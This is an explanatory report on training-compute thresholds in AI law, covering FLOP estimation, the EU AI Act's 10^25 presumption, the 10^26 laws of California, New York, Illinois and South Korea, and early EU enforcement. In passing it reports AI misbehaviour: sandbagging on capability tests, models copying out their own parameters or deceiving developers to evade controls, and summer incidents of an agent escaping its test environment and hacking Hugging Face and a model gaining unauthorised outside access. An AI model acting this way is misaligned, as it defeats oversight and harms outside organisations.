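# Compute thresholds, capability tiers and permits for frontier AI training

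## What training compute is and what a threshold can trigger

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, governments have written rules that single out these models for oversight, chiefly because some of their abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can help attackers as well as defenders. Each rule has a trigger, which determines the models or companies it covers, and a duty, which is what the developer must do. The usual trigger has been training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

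### How a developer trains a model

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers used in a long chain of multiplications and additions. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and training is the search for good values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

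A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. The developer first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers, and then usually applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

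The finished model also uses computation to answer users. Engineers call this inference, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, found that every existing threshold counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week.

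Lawmakers have used both measures. A threshold in FLOP applies to a training run, while one in FLOP/s applies to a computing cluster, whatever its use. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties for large training runs and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for cloud companies with fast-networked clusters above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

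### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

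The formula uses only active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, so a count based on the full figure would be about 23 times too high. The formula also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text, but this omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, estimated the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count.

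The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, perform about 10^25 FLOP when run at 40% utilization for 30 days (2.6 million seconds).

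Utilization is the least certain input. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Peak speed can also mislead, because the same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Even so, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The European Commission (2025), whose guidelines on general-purpose models set out both formulas, asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. A run reported at 0.9 × 10^25 could therefore actually be above or below 10^25.

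*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute that Thomson Reuters, an information company, used to train a finished Qwen model further. Continued pre-training ran on 128 Nvidia B200 chips for just under twelve days and used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Two reinforcement-learning stages, including the judge models that scored the answers, added 2.0 × 10^23, for a total of 4.6 × 10^23. The company estimated utilization at 85% for the longest stage, well above the usual range. Had it assumed 30% throughout, the total would have been less than half as large.

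Which stages of training are counted matters as much as how their compute is calculated. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. In the Thomson project, reinforcement learning took 44% of the company's own compute. That total excludes the original training of Qwen, and including it would lower the share. The 2024 advice suited models with light post-training, but it now leaves out a substantial part of the compute.

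### Why more compute has tended to bring more capability

A larger model can represent more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to find, but both increase the compute that training requires. Researchers have measured this relationship in scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Predicting text well requires grammar, then facts, then something like reasoning, so useful abilities have tended to improve as the error fell, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, where scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Compute also predicts a model's average score across many tests better than its score on any single test.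 Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and the link between compute and ability has loosened as developers shift effort into post-training.

### Four possible triggers

A rule can look at the number of parameters, at training compute, at measured capability or at the size of the developer.

Parameter count is simple but has few other advantages as a measure. It does not reflect how long the developer trained the model. Among the small models that the European Commission examined, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while another with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also raise the count by adding experts, or lower it by pruning parameters that contribute little, without much effect on the model's ability.

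Training compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data it is trained on. The developer can estimate it before the run starts, and the cost gives them good reason to. Heim and Koessler put chip rental at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. A cloud company can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the model. If training methods stay the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a less capable model.

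The weakness of compute thresholds is that training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with danger, but none of these correlations is tight. *Beyond Training* also lists four techniques, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier ability while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference.

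Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger than training compute. A rule based on capability might apply once a model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. But capability is hard to measure. Nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Testers have to work to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. A developer who dislikes the likely result can choose easier tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

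A developer's size, measured by revenue, research spending or users, can be known before any training run begins, and a rule based on it spares universities and start-ups. But a developer's size gives no information about a particular model.

A model can meet one trigger and fall well below another. A revenue test would probably cover Thomson, because Thomson Reuters is a large company, but the model's own training used less than a twentieth of the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Whether a capability rule would cover Thomson depends on the ability tested. On the company's benchmarks, which lean towards legal work, it averaged 78.5, against 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but it trailed by 17 points in coding.

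Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should combine compute thresholds with capability tests. Compute is easy to measure but crude, so it suits an "initial filter" that brings a model to an authority's attention. Capability tests take more work but reveal more, so they should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. The argument is persuasive as long as few dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, but *Beyond Training* describes four techniques that give reason to doubt this will last.

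### Four duties, from reporting to permits

The lightest duty is for the developer to report a training run, its compute, its test results or its incidents to an authority. For compute, Erben and colleagues would ask for the number and type of chips, the duration of the run, the expected utilization and the basic design of the model. Reporting tells the authority only what the developer chooses to disclose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check that a compute figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

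Attestation adds a signature from a company officer, an auditor or, in some designs, a chip, confirming that a reported fact is true. If an officer or auditor signs a false statement, a court or regulator can hold the signer to account. A well-made chip would make reports harder to falsify. Attestation covers only the facts that someone asked for.

In an independent review, people whom the developer does not employ or control examine the model or the records and reach their own conclusions. Some reviewers are more independent than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes tests by the developer, by its contractors and by third parties, and describes third parties' lack of commercial and contractual ties as a distinctive strength. It would have companies disclose whether they pay the reviewers, how much time and access the reviewers get, and what the reviewers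 may publish. Reviewers can face legal as well as technical barriers to access, since companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from such bans.

The strictest duty requires a developer to stop at a defined point and wait for an authority's permit before continuing. If the authority does nothing, the run stays on hold, whereas under a reporting duty it could proceed. Under the licensing design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

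*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, distinguishes thresholds above which an activity needs a licence or monitoring from those above which it is banned. In the four proposals that give figures, bans on training start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### When a duty can apply

The same duty has different effects at different points in a model's life, because knowledge grows as the chances to intervene shrink.

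| Moment | What the developer knows | What an authority can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, chips and data | The whole run |
| During training | Compute so far, and test results for intermediate versions | The rest of the run |
| Before internal use | First test results for the trained model | Work by the model inside the company |
| Before release | Test results for the version that customers will get | Public access |

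A duty that starts at a model's release comes too late to address internal use or theft before then. A company can use a new model to write its software or run its experiments months before any customer sees it, and a thief can copy the model during that time.

Compute can serve as a trigger at all four moments, but capability can do so only once there is something to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international power to pause training, favors compute because it lets an authority step in before a dangerous ability appears. The drawback is that the authority must decide with little information. Erben and colleagues would require a notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final.

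All of this assumes a training run with a beginning and an end. Some developers may instead keep updating one model for years, adding compute each time. A rule that covers them has to state how much further training makes the model a new one and triggers the duties again.

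## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains the main compute threshold now in effect. Its chapter on general-purpose models applies to every provider, meaning any company or other body, wherever it is based, that develops or commissions a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

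The Act divides general-purpose models into two classes. Providers of ordinary models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test and secure them and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

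Training compute helps determine which models fall into each class. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate either language or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and is set in the AI Act itself.

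### Presumption, notice and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a provider who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

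The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and the two-week deadline can pass before training begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The provider can continue training without waiting for a reply. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute.

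A provider can attach arguments to its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The natural evidence is benchmark scores, or a forecast of them if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. Safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. Filing the arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

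The standard for rebuttal changes even though the threshold is fixed, because the Commission does not tie "most advanced" to any set level of ability. It also considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. As the leading models improve, the provider of a model just over the threshold should find it easier to rebut the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this overall judgment. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the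 tools it can use.

A designated model's extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons. If a provider's model crosses 10^25 and the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the duties still start at the crossing, and the Commission can both designate the model and fine the company. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, though it may protect trade secrets.

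### Which computation counts

Under the Commission's general rule, providers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data are public. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. A provider that merges several models must count the compute used to train each one.

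Providers can leave out:

- evaluations and other diagnostic tests
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one
- repeated calculations that merely save memory

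The exemption for distillation is the most generous. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, then distil it into a small model for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure that covers only generating training text with the parent and training the small model. The small model might inherit much of the parent's ability and still fall below the threshold. The company would have separate duties for the parent if it put that model on the market, which in the Commission's reading includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others.

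The accounting rules do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the compute used for its parameter updates clearly counts. The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning are in effect private synthetic data, so on the most natural reading the compute used to generate them counts too, even for attempts that score badly. The rules are less clear about the compute used to run a grader, as opposed to training one, but it probably counts under the general rule.

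Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not reduce the total. The 30% margin of error applies to the provider's "best judgement", and the provider must document the assumptions behind that judgement.

The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later training by the same provider. Compute from updates counts toward the threshold, and a model that starts below 10^25 can cross it long after release.

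Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as an exceptional case. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its Qwen model, which is above the lower cutoff but far below the higher one.

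For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Someone who passes the one-third threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added less than a third of the first company's compute. Neither would have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it itself.

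### A worked example

A hypothetical company plans to build Heron, a mixture-of-experts model with 60 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training, because generation requires only a forward pass through the model.

The company will pre-train Heron on 20 trillion tokens. One trillion of them are private synthetic text, the best fifth of 5 trillion tokens generated by an older model with 100 billion active parameters. In reinforcement learning, Heron will generate 5 trillion tokens of attempts and train on all of them.

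| Activity | Calculation | Compute | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing synthetic text | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes, including the rejected text |
| Writing attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 × 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Updating parameters in reinforcement learning | 6 × 6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
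| Failed experiments | Company's estimate | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the reward model | Company's estimate | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | Company's estimate | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |

The counted items come to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company reports 1.1 × 10^25. Heron's pre-training compute alone is well below the 10^25 threshold.

If the company settles on this plan before training, it has two weeks from then to give notice. If it first plans only 1 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, the total is about 8.7 × 10^24, so it does not have to give notice. If it later decides to extend that stage to 5 trillion tokens, the two weeks start when it makes that decision.

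For a model this close to the threshold, a cautious estimate of 0.85 × 10^25 would be within 30% of the true total and would require no notice. Between roughly 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25, the rule cannot reliably separate models above the threshold from those below it, although it works well for a model several times larger.

The company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Heron scores far below the leading models. If it fails, or doesn't try, Heron is a systemic-risk model. A software firm that then trains Heron further remains a customer if it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to 19% of the original compute, but becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model if it uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 38%.

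### What a provider above the line must do

*Article 55* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In the Commission's view, these include theft of the model's parameters and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company.

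Most of the detail on how to meet Article 55 is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The article itself lists no tests and sets no pass mark. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a framework for managing risk and examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory also defines risk tiers by what the model can do, decides in advance which tiers it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. The regime thus combines a compute threshold with capability tiers, much as Heim and Koessler advised.

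Signatories also agree to use qualified, independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full assessment. It can also skip them if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

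The second exception could weaken the duty considerably. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent. A company that sets demanding terms for evaluators may find that none qualify. The AI Office would need to check both whether and how the company searched for them.

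By August 2025 the signatories to the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show that it complies with Article 55, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions and more requests for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can do. These are formal European technical standards that will eventually replace the Code.

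### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two weeks before those powers took effect, it adopted procedural rules for using them. According to a summary by the law firm Sorainen, the rules cover access to models for the Commission's own evaluations.

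A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the timetable but left the dates for general-purpose models in place. It moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's announcement accompanying the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

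The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes a clear change from the cooperative approach of the first year. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 providers got requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

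The first real test concerns incidents from the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

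By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews, and adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

The Act's wording leaves room for that disagreement. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Yet the Commission expects providers to manage risk from the start of pre-training, and Article 55 mentions risks from development. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, who finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems used inside a company. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, the Act will have much less force in the months before release,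 when a company may already be running its most capable model.

In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

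Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator. The AI Office has been quick to ask questions, and the incidents gave it specific things to ask about, but its information still comes mostly from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute. Verification would take staff as well as technology. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

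### Whether the line should move

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. The first was GPT-4, released in 2023, and during 2024 developers announced about two more each month. The total must now be much higher, since many companies can afford to rent the chips for a training run of that size.

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it contains no formula or schedule. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The paper also puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in around 20 months, so even a threshold of 10^26 would soon need another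 review.

A higher threshold would spare companies like Heron's the work of assessing models that are no longer near the frontier. It would also leave out any unusually efficient model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 if the model does enough extra computation while answering. Such a model is already below the current threshold. The Commission can still designate it under Annex XIII, but it must first learn that the model exists and then justify designating it individually.

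## The 10^26 threshold in US and South Korean law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. No known model had used that much compute at the time. President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, but California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since written the same threshold into their own rules.

### The executive order of 2023

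The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing or intending to develop a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company had to describe its training activities and how it protected them from theft and sabotage. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how it secured them, and how the model had performed in adversarial tests, but it did not need permission to continue.

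For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are far smaller than chatbots, but even a small one might help someone design a pathogen.

Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster whose machines were linked by fast networking in one data centre and could together exceed 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. The cluster reports would have shown the government which companies could cross the model threshold, regardless of what those companies said about their training runs.

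In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system under which companies would report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began.

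The states that adopted the 10^26 figure did not adopt the order's other two thresholds. Their laws don't cover a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, and no state collects reports on who owns large clusters.

### How three states adopted the number

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered.

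SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold but mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices. New York then amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the developers of the largest models operate in all three states. So far only California's is in force, and Congress is considering bills that would override state law.

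The California, New York and Illinois texts define a frontier model in nearly identical terms, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA's reproduction of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *S. 8828*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heron, the hypothetical model that just crossed the EU's threshold, would need more than nine times as much compute to qualify.

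The statutes contain almost no other rules for counting compute. The European Commission has explained how to treat synthetic data, failed experiments, distillation and margins of error, but the state laws mention none of these. A developer near the threshold therefore has some freedom to decide what to count. New York could settle these questions by regulation, because the RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules.

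The state laws mostly don't cover companies that build on other companies' models. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. This leaves the same gap as the EU's one-third rule. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the law covers neither company. California also cannot designate such a model on its own initiative, as the Commission can. The Illinois definition is worded more loosely, and a court might read it to include the second company.

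### What developers must do

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report does not have to include training compute, so the public cannot tell from it how far above the threshold a model is. A developer that decides it is below the threshold does not have to file anything.

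Much heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased parameters, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification. Its release reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

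All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

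Each company chooses the capability thresholds at which its safeguards change, and no state prescribes a test or a pass mark. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. But a company that breaks its own published framework can now be fined, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

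The laws also cover models that the public cannot yet use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The EU's AI Act is less clear, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers internal use.

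The main differences between the three laws are in deadlines, filings and outside checks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
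| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and neither statute gives the regulator grounds to refuse one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Both regulators can ask for more information in the statement, and training compute would be an obvious addition.

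The short deadlines have limited effect because few events count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the California committee's analysis, the restriction to actual harm was one of the changes the bill's author made to meet objections. Under these definitions, the hack of Hugging Face last summer would probably be reportable only if the OpenAI agent had also deceived its developer. The European Commission, by contrast, treats the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident in itself.

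The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers, while the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. The fines for the main duties also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but none of the three statutes sets a fine for them if they don't.

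### The Illinois audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An earlier version of California's bill included audits from 2030, but its author dropped them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement before the final version.

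Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. In its report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material departures from the law and explain how it did the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

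These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit confirms only that companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore satisfy the law by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit should be most useful when a company adopts a strong framework but doesn't fully follow it.

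### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of AI systems above a training-compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The government can therefore change it without new legislation, which California cannot do.

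The South Korean decree requires more than reaching 10^26. It also considers whether the system uses the most advanced technology and whether it could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A provider in the EU has to argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, while in Korea the extra conditions are part of the definition. The Korean approach exempts older models once they no longer use the most advanced technology, but makes it harder for a company to know before training whether the duties will apply.

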